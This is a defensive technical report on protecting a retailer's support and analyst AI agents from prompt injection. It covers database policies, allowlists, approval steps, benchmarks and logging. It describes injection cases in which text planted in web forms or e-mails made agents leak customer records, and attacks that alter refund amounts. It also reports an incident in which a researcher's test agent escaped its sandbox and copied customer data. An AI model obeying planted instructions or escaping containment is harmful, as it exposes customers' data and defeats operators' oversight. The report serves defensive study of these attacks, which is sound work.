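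*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) reports similar speeds for a successor, Passant, on five database systems, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server. In more detailed tests on one of them, a single query was noticeably slower because Passant had to replace a shortcut the database normally takes. Passant doesn't yet cover queries that look for missing records, such as a query for customers who have never placed an order.

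A different FlowGuard policy, which drops any result based on fewer than three people, could reduce the records the analyst's agent can reach. The analyst could then ask for late parcels by city, but a query for one customer's address would return nothing. As with constrained decoding, someone could still combine the answers to several permitted queries.

### Who marks a row as sanitised

The database enforces the mark exactly, but it can't check whether the mark is correct. Summers and colleagues suggest that a row could be marked as safe after validating the user or checking the text for patterns. A pattern check has the same weakness as a list of forbidden phrases. A classifier would do better, but if it misses 5% of attacks, those tickets will enter the database marked as safe. Staff and software may then trust them more than unmarked tickets.

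The retailer can avoid judging the text by setting the mark according to the type of field. It could keep dates, statuses and order numbers in tables whose rows are always marked true, and messages, delivery notes and names in tables whose rows are always marked false. The analyst's agent could then write any query over the structured data without receiving text written by outsiders. No account that the agent uses should have permission to change a mark.

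The support agent gains much less from this policy because its job is to answer messages, and the policy would hide all of them. If the retailer marked the messages as safe so that the agent could read them, the retailer would again be relying on a filter.

### What happens after data leave the database

A policy inside the database has no effect on text that the agent has already received. If the agent copies part of a ticket into an e-mail, it runs no query, so FlowGuard has nothing to check. Summers and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with harm that builds up over several queries that each comply with policy. Tools outside the database keep different kinds of records, or none, and nobody has found a common way to follow data across them.

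*Environment Steering*, from the same Columbia group, proposes a way to address part of this problem. It represents the agent's tool calls and their results as database tables. A new tool call becomes a proposed row, and a policy can require that the row's values come from a particular source. In one test, an agent had to reorder a shirt while an advertisement urged it to buy diet pills as well. The policy accepted only a product number from the customer's order history. The retailer could similarly require that the customer number in every lookup come from the login record.

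If a call breaks a policy, the software blocks it and reports to the agent which condition failed and where to find a permitted value. On AgentDyn, agents that had to stop at the first violation had a task completion rate 36.2 points lower than undefended agents, while agents that received this explanation had a rate 6.5 points higher. With the Qwen3 235B model, the system completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded.

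That zero is weaker than it looks. In AgentDyn, the information the agent needs and the planted instruction often arrive in the same document, so no policy about sources can separate them. For those cases, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues had a language model judge whether the text contained instructions to the agent. A support ticket mixes the two in the same way, so the retailer would again depend on a model's judgement. Across four benchmarks and five models, average attack success fell to between 0.2% and 14%. A language model also wrote the policies for most individual tasks, working from examples the researchers had corrected by hand, and some of its policies were too strict or missed something.

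Customer data can also leak through saved results. In *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, Sangaraju and Vissa (2026) consider a finance agent that uses income data to list high-value customers and saves the list in a shared store, where a marketing agent that is not allowed to see incomes can later retrieve it. In their experiments, a store that checked only the contents of saved results had a leakage rate of 18.8% to 25.5%. Checking which columns each result came from removed the leaks, but only once the store's records of those columns were between 75% and 90% complete.

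The retailer would have the same problem, although Sangaraju and Vissa were not studying prompt injection. If the agent saved an answer about one customer's order and reused it for another customer, the per-customer view would not prevent the disclosure, because the agent would not run a new query. The simplest protection is to save nothing from one ticket to the next.

### Whether developers must predict every query

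Summers and colleagues object that the design patterns confine agents to predefined queries, so developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This accurately describes the action-selector pattern. If nobody thought of lost gift cards, the retailer's agent can't look one up. The objection applies less well to the SQL agent with a fixed plan, because the model writes a new query for each question. That agent gives up only the follow-up query it might have written after reading the results.

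*Data Flow Control* groups the patterns with CaMeL and FIDES and says that such defences block safe actions because they don't track data flows. But CaMeL and FIDES do track data flows, by labelling the values an agent handles. *Environment Steering* more accurately says that these systems label data in the agent's program but can't directly express a rule about which database records a value came from.

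Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a loss of usefulness in exchange for a guarantee. The FIDES results suggest that this loss can be large. Data Flow Control gives an agent more freedom in the queries it writes, but it also makes the agent less useful because its strict policy withholds all unchecked text from it.

Data Flow Control suits the analyst's agent well, because that agent has to answer questions nobody foresaw but rarely needs a customer's exact words. The support agent needs the customer's words but perhaps only a dozen kinds of lookup, which a programmer can write in advance. The objection about predicting queries therefore matters less for support. The retailer could check this by listing the lookups that staff made for a month of closed tickets. If a dozen kinds cover nearly all of them, the rest can go to staff.

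The support agent would then work in three steps, and no model that has read the ticket would write a query. A model without tools reads the ticket and picks a type of problem from a fixed list. The application runs the matching lookup through the per-customer view. A model without tools then writes a draft from the ticket and the result.

### What untrusted text can still change

An attack can still succeed against an agent with a fixed plan if the plan leaves important details open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. A plan for the retailer that consisted only of "run a query, then save a draft" would have the same flaw. The plan has to fix the query itself and the source of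 the customer number.

Even then, the ticket can influence what the draft says. In another of their examples, an assistant plans to read the day's calendar and e-mail the schedule to the user's manager. Text in a calendar entry can change anything in the body of the e-mail, but it can't change the recipient or add another message. At the retailer, a planted instruction could make the draft promise a refund, give a false delivery date or include a link to a fraudulent site.

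An attacker who gets a false statement into the letter often gains little, because the letter goes back to the person who wrote the ticket. The danger is greater when the statement comes from a gift message or a pasted scam e-mail, because it then reaches an honest customer under the retailer's name.

FIDES could block such a draft under a stricter rule that also requires the body to be trusted, but that rule would block every reply written by a model that had read the ticket. A more practical remedy is for the application to insert the delivery date, the order number and the address of the returns page from the retailer's own records, and for the model to write only the sentences around them. The application could also remove any other link or date. A planted instruction could still make the model's sentences rude or misleading, and only someone who reads the draft would notice.

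## Controlling how data leaves the agent

A misled agent can disclose a customer's record only if its output reaches someone who should not see it, so the retailer needs to control every route out, including those that don't look like sending a message. These controls matter most when permissions and filters have failed.

| Route | How data could leave | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a customer | The text includes someone else's details | Recipient taken from the account, limit on records per answer |
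| Links and images | A screen requests a web address that carries data | Allowlist of addresses, or plain-text display |
| E-mail and chat messages | The agent chooses the wrong recipient | Fixed recipients |
| Writes to shared tables | An outsider can read the new row | Write access only to tables that outsiders can't see |
| Network requests | A tool contacts an outside server | Blocked network access, with listed exceptions |

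An allowlist is a list of the only permitted destinations or actions. For network requests, the retailer can block all outside connections from the agent's server, including the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address, except those needed for the few services the agent uses. This doesn't stop an employee's browser from loading an outside image in the agent's answer, so the retailer needs a separate control on what the screen displays.

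The simplest control is to display answers as plain text. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an administrator can block all images and clickable links in agents' answers. According to Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs*, users then see a brief message about their organisation's policy instead. Freshdesk, a customer-support product, is less strict. It shows a link to an unapproved site as text with brackets around the dot, and can also stop support staff from sending such links. Plain text prevents automatic leaks, but someone could still be tricked into typing the address by hand.

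An allowlist keeps approved links working. The one in Jitterbit's App Builder, a tool for making business software, starts empty, so it removes every outside link until an administrator adds an entry. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes how the company's workplace search product instead flags or removes any link it can't trace to a trusted source, including addresses the model has invented. This would suit an agent that cites many documents, but the retailer would have to decide which sources to trust, and even a staff note may contain a link from a customer's e-mail.

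These link controls don't stop an agent from leaking data in an ordinary e-mail. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) discusses a test in which the security company Zenity copied the design of an agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. An instruction planted in an e-mail could make the copy reply to the sender with customer data. The retailer can prevent this kind of leak by having the application send replies only to the address on a verified customer's account and include only that customer's data.

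### How Salesforce's allowlist failed twice

Salesforce's Agentforce shows how much protection an outbound allowlist can give and how it can fail. Many Salesforce customers have a public web form that saves each enquiry as a sales lead, much as the retailer's contact form saves each one as a ticket. An Agentforce agent with access to other customer records may later read the enquiry.

On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw in Salesforce Agentforce that it named ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News, text planted in a sales-lead form could make the agent send customer data to an outside address when an employee asked it to process the lead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that contact details, information about planned sales and internal communications were at risk.

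Salesforce already had a list of sites from which its pages could load content. The first failure was that one domain stayed on the list after its registration had expired and anyone could buy it for as little as $5.

Salesforce recovered the domain and, from 8 September 2025, enforced an allowlist of trusted addresses on its AI agents' output. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Salesforce called the allowlist a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for use "after a successful prompt injection". That description is fair because the change stopped agents from sending data to unlisted web addresses, but they could still read public form submissions and query customer records.

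The software enforces the list by redacting untrusted addresses from the agent's answer before anyone sees it. In June 2026, Zenity reported that an attacker could evade this redaction without a Salesforce account and without any employee clicking anything. This time the fault was in the software that applied the allowlist, which had missed a case, rather than in the allowlist itself.

Salesforce completed its fix for the redaction on 18 August 2026, and Zenity published its findings, under the name SalesBleed, on 24 September. Poireault reports that the test retrieved company names and deal sizes, but Zenity said an attacker could have used a planted instruction to request anything the agent's query tool could reach. In a typical installation, that includes accounts and contacts. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, adds that the researchers could make Agentforce post phishing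 messages in Slack, where a colleague would be likely to trust them.

The August fix closed the gap in the redaction. Like the allowlist before it, it did not narrow the agent's query rights or stop the agent from reading what strangers typed into a form. Zenity warned that other companies' agents have the same latent weakness if they meet three conditions, which are in effect Willison's. At the retailer, the per-customer view would limit the damage from a similar gap to one record.

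An allowlist can also fail when every entry is correct and the software enforces it perfectly, because a trusted service may pass data on. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a flaw that let data out through Microsoft's own search engine, which many companies would allow without much thought. New gaps are still appearing. On 3 December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three ways for an unread e-mail to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that Cato knows of no affected customers.

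The retailer's list should be short, and one person should check regularly that each domain still belongs to the company the retailer meant to trust. PromptArmor, a security company, advises Salesforce customers to avoid wildcard entries, which permit a whole group of addresses, if they would cover sites where anyone can upload content. It also recommends a separate browser setting that permits images only from the sites that need to supply them. This setting would make a single mistake in the redaction software less likely to cause a leak.

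### Limiting how much each answer can contain

A limit on answer size is useful when data leaves by a route that the retailer permits. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed another Agentforce flaw, PipeLeak, in which the data left by email, so a list of trusted web addresses did not block it. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that a single form submission could make the agent send out many lead records at once.

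Limiting the number of rows each query returns doesn't cap the total data an agent can release, because the agent can run more than one query. The security company Tenable tested a Copilot Studio agent with a tool that appeared to fetch one booking at a time. When the researchers asked for several bookings, the agent ran the tool several times and put all the results, including other customers' card details, in one message.

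The retailer should therefore limit the total as well. Suppose its analyst's agent may return up to 100 individual customer records per answer. Copying all 200,000 records would take 2,000 queries, which software could run quickly. Adding a limit of 500 records a day would extend the copying to 400 days and reduce the number of records within reach in one session from 200,000 to 500.

Ordinary software has to keep this count, and it should keep it per employee, because a per-session count would reset whenever someone opened a new session. It should count customers as well as rows and limit the length of the answer, since one row can combine many people's details.

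The limit hinders legitimate bulk work. If the retailer has to recall a kettle that 3,000 people bought, the analyst can't get their names from the agent that day. The limit also does little to stop a single record from leaking, so it can't replace the per-customer view for the support agent.

### Human approval for a few actions

Salesforce also added human approval to Agentforce before either allowlist fix. According to two notices in its *Security Advisories*, it began requiring confirmation on 14 August 2025 for two actions that update customers' contact details, and on 25 August for eight more, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and adding a comment to a support case. It warned that agents would ask for confirmation "more frequently" and advised customers to require it for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

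In the later PipeLeak case, Salesforce and Capsule disagreed about whether manual approval was an adequate defence. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the leak "configuration-specific", pointing to the approval setting that customers could switch on. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and blamed insecure default settings. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said it had fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for e-mail actions. Customer-built actions can still send e-mail without approval unless someone switches the approval setting on, according to Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*.

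Capsule is right about defaults, because many companies never change them. But its objection to approval is too broad. An agent that works alone on most tasks and waits for a person's approval on a few is still useful, though it is hard to keep the number of approvals small.

Approvals multiply because each ticket can involve several actions and each new risk is a reason to require another approval. On a sale day with 10,000 tickets, four one-minute approvals per ticket would occupy about 83 people for eight hours. One approval per ticket would still need about 21. A retailer with fewer staff would get hurried clicks instead of careful checks. Most developers in Anthropic's test approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that hurried reviewers would approve harmful actions too.

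The retailer can avoid most of these requests by making routine actions safe without approval. Standard letters and lookups through the per-customer view don't need approval. If the agent can answer four fifths of tickets this way, staff have 2,000 drafts to check on the sale day, which is about four people's work. Approval can then cover refunds, changes to contact details, large exports and letters that a model has written.

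Approval works when the person can see what data will leave and has enough information to judge it. An employee reading a draft can spot a promised refund or a strange link, but probably won't know whether a delivery address belongs to the customer. The application can compare addresses, telephone numbers and order numbers in the draft with the customer's record and highlight any that don't match. This helps the employee but can't guarantee that the draft is safe, because the check would miss details that the model had reworded or encoded.

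An employee must approve outgoing data, since the customer who wrote the ticket may be the attacker. The software must hold the message until the employee decides, because a warning alone is not enough. CSO Online reports that in a Copilot Studio flaw, which Capsule disclosed alongside PipeLeak, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour but the customer data left anyway. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

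### The retailer's reply, summary and export

The retailer needs different controls for replies to customers, case summaries for staff, and exports of many customers' records.

| Output | Controls | Honest work blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Goes only to the address on the account. The application inserts links from a short allowlist. No outside images. Staff approve text written by a model. | Copying in a customer's partner, or linking to a manufacturer's manual |
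| Internal summary | Plain text on the ticket page. The agent can't post it to chat or e-mail it. | Alerting the warehouse automatically, or showing a photograph of a damaged sofa |
| Export | An employee runs it. The file goes to one company folder. A second person approves more than 100 customers. | Sending a courier an urgent list late in the evening |

Fixing the recipient of replies protects customers only if the address in the account record is correct. An attacker who could get the agent to change the e-mail address on a customer's account would receive every later reply, which is one more reason to give the agent read-only access to the database. If the address has changed in the past few days, staff should confirm it with the customer using older contact details. This will delay some replies to customers who have simply moved to a new e-mail provider.

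The Slack finding shows that an internal summary needs controls too, even though it stays inside the company. An employee may trust a link more when it comes from the company's own agent. The application itself can add one clickable link, to the original ticket, where staff can open the customer's photograph. This adds only a few seconds to each case.

The export could disclose the most records, so the support agent should have no export tool. For exports by employees, one model is a rule that Salesforce has described for customers with its Shield security product. It requires extra proof of identity when an on-screen export exceeds 10,000 records. That threshold is too high for the retailer, since an export just below it would contain 5% of all customers. Proof of identity also protects mainly against a stolen login, and doesn't help when a genuine employee exports a list because a misled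 agent recommended it. If an export covers more than 100 customers, a colleague should therefore check who asked for the data, which columns the file contains and who will receive it.

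## Testing the defences and watching for misuse

Permissions, filters and approval steps can all fail unnoticed, so the retailer should attack its own agent before customers depend on it and keep watching once the agent is in use. A useful test produces four figures.

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. It means little without the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. The retailer should count false refusals separately from other failures, because an employee handles a wrongly refused ticket, while a wrong answer may go out in a confidently worded letter. It should also count the customers whose records each successful attack exposes, which it can do safely by testing on a copy of the database filled with invented customers.

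Many of the results quoted so far come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, before they built CaMeL. It contains 97 tasks and 629 security cases, in which the agent works on an ordinary task while one of its tools returns text planted by an attacker with a different goal. AgentDojo checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. A successful attack counts once whether the agent gives away one record or thousands, so the retailer has to measure for itself how many records an attack could expose.

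### An attacker who knows the defence

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, but a real attacker can study a defence before trying to get past it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe how Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including marking and classifiers, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

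Those twelve defences all tried to make the model, or a filter beside it, recognise planted text. Progent, CaMeL and FIDES instead use ordinary software outside the model to decide which actions to allow. Their developers had also tested them mainly against fixed attacks, although Progent's had tried some adapted ones. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated the tests with adapted attacks. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same principle as these three defences.

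They ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and repeated the whole study three times. Their adapted attack targeted the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules. The table shows average attack success, and its last row shows the share of users' tasks completed during the attacks.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
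|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut average attack success about sixfold, and an attack adapted to deceive the rule-writing model did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptations also made the attack less persuasive to the agent. Its low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weaker attack as to Progent.

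The office-work results are no evidence that Progent works, because every attack also failed against the undefended agent. In a typical task, the agent only had to summarise a day's appointments, and it ignored the planted text. Even when the researchers asked it directly, the model could carry out only three of the six planted goals. The retailer should run its own test attacks with the defences off as well as on, because an attack that fails without them can't show whether they work.

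Progent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task, which would be noticeably expensive on a day with 10,000 tickets. The retailer could avoid most of those calls by having a programmer write the rules once. Narisetty and colleagues left open whether an attacker could succeed using only actions that the rules permit.

### Attacks that leave the task in place

*Beyond Instruction Override*, Amazon's November 2026 benchmark, tests attacks that alter one detail of the agent's existing task, such as an amount, a recipient or a sentence in a letter, rather than giving it a new task. In one case, the user tells the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a claim for $1,074.99, and the attack succeeds if the agent pays the higher amount.

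The benchmark defines an injection by whether the writer has authority over what the text is used to decide, so text can count as an attack even if it contains no instruction. A buyer may explain why they want a refund, but has no right to decide what the order record allows. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a false reason would be misinformation, not an injection.

The researchers designed 111 cases, had two people check each one independently, and kept 90. The cases cover an office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. The researchers tested five models against 1,433 attacks, with no defence and with each of seven defences. The table gives averages across the models, and its results for honest tasks come from runs without an attack.

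| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator, which removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT's isolator plus checks against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS, which checks the evidence for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
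| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely helped here, although it had cut attacks sixfold in June. Its rules had to allow the refund tool because settling a dispute requires it, and they couldn't specify the correct amount in advance because it becomes known only during the work. Across two models examined more closely, Progent blocked only 8 of 116 altered calls.

CaMeL's 1.3% is less impressive than it looks because the agent failed 87% of its legitimate tasks, which left it few chances to do harm. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack in its developers' earlier tests on AgentDojo. Such a large difference between two sets of tasks is a good reason for the retailer to test on its own closed tickets rather than rely on a published score.

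DRIFT's isolator gave the best compromise, but it stopped some kinds of attack more often than others. Attacks that directly demanded an outcome succeeded 2.4% of the time, while those that misstated a current fact succeeded 12.1% of the time. A false fact can look like ordinary evidence, so a filter has little to detect. Across the five models tested without defences, the attack success rate ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Newer models may resist these attacks better.

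The retailer's tests should therefore include tickets with false refund amounts, invented policies and wrong delivery dates. It can protect refund amounts the same way as delivery dates in letters, by having the application take the amount from the order record.

### What model providers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's tests and risks, includes results from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing attacks that had worked across different models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% within ten tries and 1.0% within fifteen. In the tool-use scenarios, the closest to a support agent, the rate was 0.0%. Within fifteen tries, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% of the time against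 most others.

Such scores can change when the test changes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within fifteen tries for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September card lists 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results, which probably explains much of the rise. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

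OpenAI's figures show that indirect attacks succeed far more often than direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks. The retailer can't use these numbers to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because the two companies tested with different attacks.

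A company should also ask which safeguards were switched on during testing. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a web-browsing agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without additional safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. A company that rents the model and builds its own agent may not get those safeguards.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the retailer runs 300 independent test attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

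(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If all 300 of the retailer's test attacks fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of tries gives a rough upper limit on that rate. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so the limit there is about 2.3%. To lower its own limit to 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 tries without a success. The attacks would have to differ, because 300 slight rewordings of one ticket test little more than the original does.

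If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Multiplying that chance by the number of records the agent can read gives the expected number of records lost, assuming that a successful attack takes all of them.

| Success rate per try | Chance of a success in 100 tries | Shared account (200,000 records) | Work queue (40 records) | Per-customer view (1 record) |
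|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 126,800 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 19,000 | 3.8 | 0.10 |

With the shared account, the retailer would lose either all the records or none, and the expected loss is an average of the two outcomes. Even if the model resisted attacks ten times better, the expected loss would still be 19,000 records. The per-customer view reduces it to less than one record without any improvement in the model. If each successful attack exposed a different customer's record, the expected loss under the view would be slightly higher, at an average of one record per 100 tries.

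These calculations assume that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. Published results don't fit that assumption. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try and 63.0% within a hundred. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99%. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar shortfall, rising from 17.8% on one try to 78.6% by the 200th. This is probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios but not in others. The retailer doesn't know which group its own agent belongs to.

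A 1% success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks could badly understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each try. An attacker who writes a ticket can read the reply before writing the next one, so a later attempt may have a much better chance than the first. The attacker may also be able to practise on another company's copy of the same product, where the retailer wouldn't see the attempts.

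Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, blocking the sender after ten attempts instead of a hundred would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to 9.6%, even if the model never improves.

### How WorkOS noticed its breach

The WorkOS breach of October 2026 shows that query volumes can reveal a theft, though in this case too late to stop it. The breach was caused by a security researcher's escaped test agent, not a prompt injection. The agent got into an internal tool that WorkOS staff used to look up customer accounts.

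WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identifies four gaps. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool's programming interface, which accepted a predictable credential meant only for development. The interface did not limit the rate of requests, so the agent could copy records in bulk. WorkOS's monitoring also missed the activity. The agent first got in on 25 October, but the company found out on 30 October, after the bulk copying had ended, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected customer database.

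Volume was a useful signal on the last day but apparently not on the first five, when WorkOS reports no bulk copying. An alert for a new client using a development credential might have caught the intruder earlier. WorkOS has since said it is adding alerts for unusual access patterns, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). The company also began regularly testing its internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the framework behind the escaped agent.

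The retailer has to look for changes in what the support agent does, because an alert for a new client would not catch an agent that has been misled.

### What to log

The agent's output is a poor record of attacks. When the Amazon researchers examined undefended runs in which planted text was visible, GLM-5 showed no observable reaction to it in 61.5% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.4%. The retailer would learn nothing about many failed attempts from the agent's replies. For each session, ordinary software should record:

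- the ticket number, the customer number supplied by the application, and how the application verified the customer
- the full prompt, with the source of each passage, and the versions of the model, the instructions and the filters
- every tool call and database query, with its time, the number of rows returned and the customers they belonged to
- every call that the database or another control rejected, and the reason
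- the draft, any changes by staff, the name of the person who approved it, and the address it went to

The agent's account should have no access to this log, or a misled agent could read or delete it. A log of full prompts is also a second store of customer data that is attractive to attackers. The retailer should encrypt it, let only a few investigators open it, and delete old entries on a fixed schedule. For each query result, the log can list only customer numbers, since copying the rows would add to the risk.

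### Which patterns should raise an alert

The retailer should base its thresholds on a few weeks of ordinary work. The figures below are only a starting point for an agent that uses the per-customer view.

| Signal | Ordinary work | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose rows the agent reads in one session | 1 | 2 or more |
| Queries for one ticket | 1 to 5 | More than 20 |
| Customers read per hour, compared with tickets opened | No more than one per ticket | Any excess |
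| Rejected calls in one session | 0 or 1 | 3 or more |
| Attempts to read a table outside the view | None | Any repeated attempt |
| Queries that return an invented customer | None | Any |

Comparing the number of customers the agent looks up with the number of tickets it handles works better than a fixed daily limit. On a sale day, the agent may have good reason to read 10,000 records, which would trigger a limit set for a quiet week. The retailer also adds a few invented customers to the live table. They never write in, so no genuine ticket should lead the agent to their records.

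Rejected calls need a higher threshold for alerts because models sometimes write forbidden queries by mistake, as Fei and Yang found. If 1% of legitimate tickets produced a rejected call, an alert for each would cause 100 false alarms on the sale day. Several rejections in one session are more suspicious, especially if each query is for a different customer's records. A sudden rise in rejections across all sessions more likely means that someone has changed a view or updated the model.

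Some limits should stop the session automatically. At ten queries a second and 100 records a query, software could copy all 200,000 records in under three and a half minutes, before most employees had opened the alert.

Query volumes won't reveal every attack. A reply containing another customer's address may follow an ordinary number of queries, so the retailer also needs to compare drafts with customer records, as described earlier. An inflated refund uses the expected tool and the right customer's order, so the retailer has to compare refunds paid with the order records to find it. A conventional program can do this every night.

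### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Because the agent has its own database account, the retailer can shut it out without taking down the website. In PostgreSQL, withdrawing the right to log in doesn't close connections that are already open, so the administrator has to end those as well:

```sql
ALTER ROLE support_agent NOLOGIN;

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
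WHERE usename = 'support_agent';
```

The first statement prevents new logins, and the second ends the account's current sessions. The retailer should then cancel the agent's credentials for the ticket system, e-mail and any other service, and hold every unsent draft. WorkOS took similar steps on 30 and 31 October, when it secured the tool and revoked or replaced the credentials for connected services. The retailer should rehearse the shutdown on a quiet day, with staff answering tickets by hand, and time it.

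Repairs can destroy evidence, so before anyone cleans up the ticket or corrects a setting, the retailer should copy the session logs, the planted text in its original form, the database log, and the permissions and allowlists in force at the time. It should also suspend automatic deletion and ask the platform vendor and model provider to keep their records. A digital fingerprint of each copy, stored separately, makes later changes detectable.

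The saved prompt lets investigators run the same session repeatedly on a test system, which matters because a model's output can vary and one run may not reproduce the failure. If the agent misbehaves only when the suspicious passage is included, injection is the likely cause. If it misbehaves either way, the retailer probably has an ordinary fault to fix. The list of customers in the query results shows whose records the agent read. Without that list, the retailer might have to treat all 200,000 people as affected. The saved prompt and query results may also help the retailer show later that it took reasonable care.

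WorkOS hired an outside forensics firm, according to its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). After the researcher came forward, the firm and WorkOS's security team compared the researcher's timestamps and request details with the company's logs and confirmed where the activity had come from. The researcher also said they had deleted the data and shared it with no one. WorkOS could not verify this from its logs, which covered only activity on its own systems.

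## Dividing the loss by contract

When customer records leak despite these defences, the retailer pays first and then tries to recover some of the money. Its contracts with the companies that supplied the agent largely determine how much it recovers, which on standard terms is a small part of any large loss.

A shopper has a contract with the retailer, the retailer with the platform vendor, and the vendor with the model provider. Each party can normally claim only under its own contract. Under Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), for example, nobody outside the contract can enforce it, so a shopper whose address leaked could not rely on Salesforce's promises to the retailer. A retailer that builds its own agent contracts directly with the model provider.

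### The retailer's contract with its customers

The loss starts with the retailer because shoppers gave it their details. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, argues that a company that collects data usually has some agreement to protect it, and so carries some liability for a breach. Sanders adds that he is not a lawyer, but his reasoning fits a retailer that promises in its terms of sale or privacy notice to keep customers' details secure.

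The retailer can't answer a shopper's claim by blaming its vendor, since the shopper neither chose the vendor nor agreed to its terms. A British retailer can't safely use its terms of sale to exclude liability either, because an unfair term does not bind a consumer. Shoppers may also have claims in negligence or under data protection law that don't depend on a contract.

### What vendors and model providers promise

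To recover money from its vendor, the retailer has to show that the vendor broke a promise. Salesforce promises "appropriate" safeguards for customers' data, including measures designed to prevent unauthorised access or disclosure "other than by Customer or Users". This is a promise to maintain safeguards, so a leak does not by itself prove a breach of contract.

Salesforce also warrants that its documents describe those safeguards accurately and that it will not materially reduce the overall security of its services. If it breaches either warranty and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days, the customer may end the contract and recover prepaid fees for the remaining term. These are the customer's only remedies for breach of warranty. With four months left on a prepaid £120,000 annual subscription, the refund would be £40,000. A retailer that wants damages would do better to rely on the promise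 of safeguards, or on Salesforce's separate duty to take reasonable care of confidential information.

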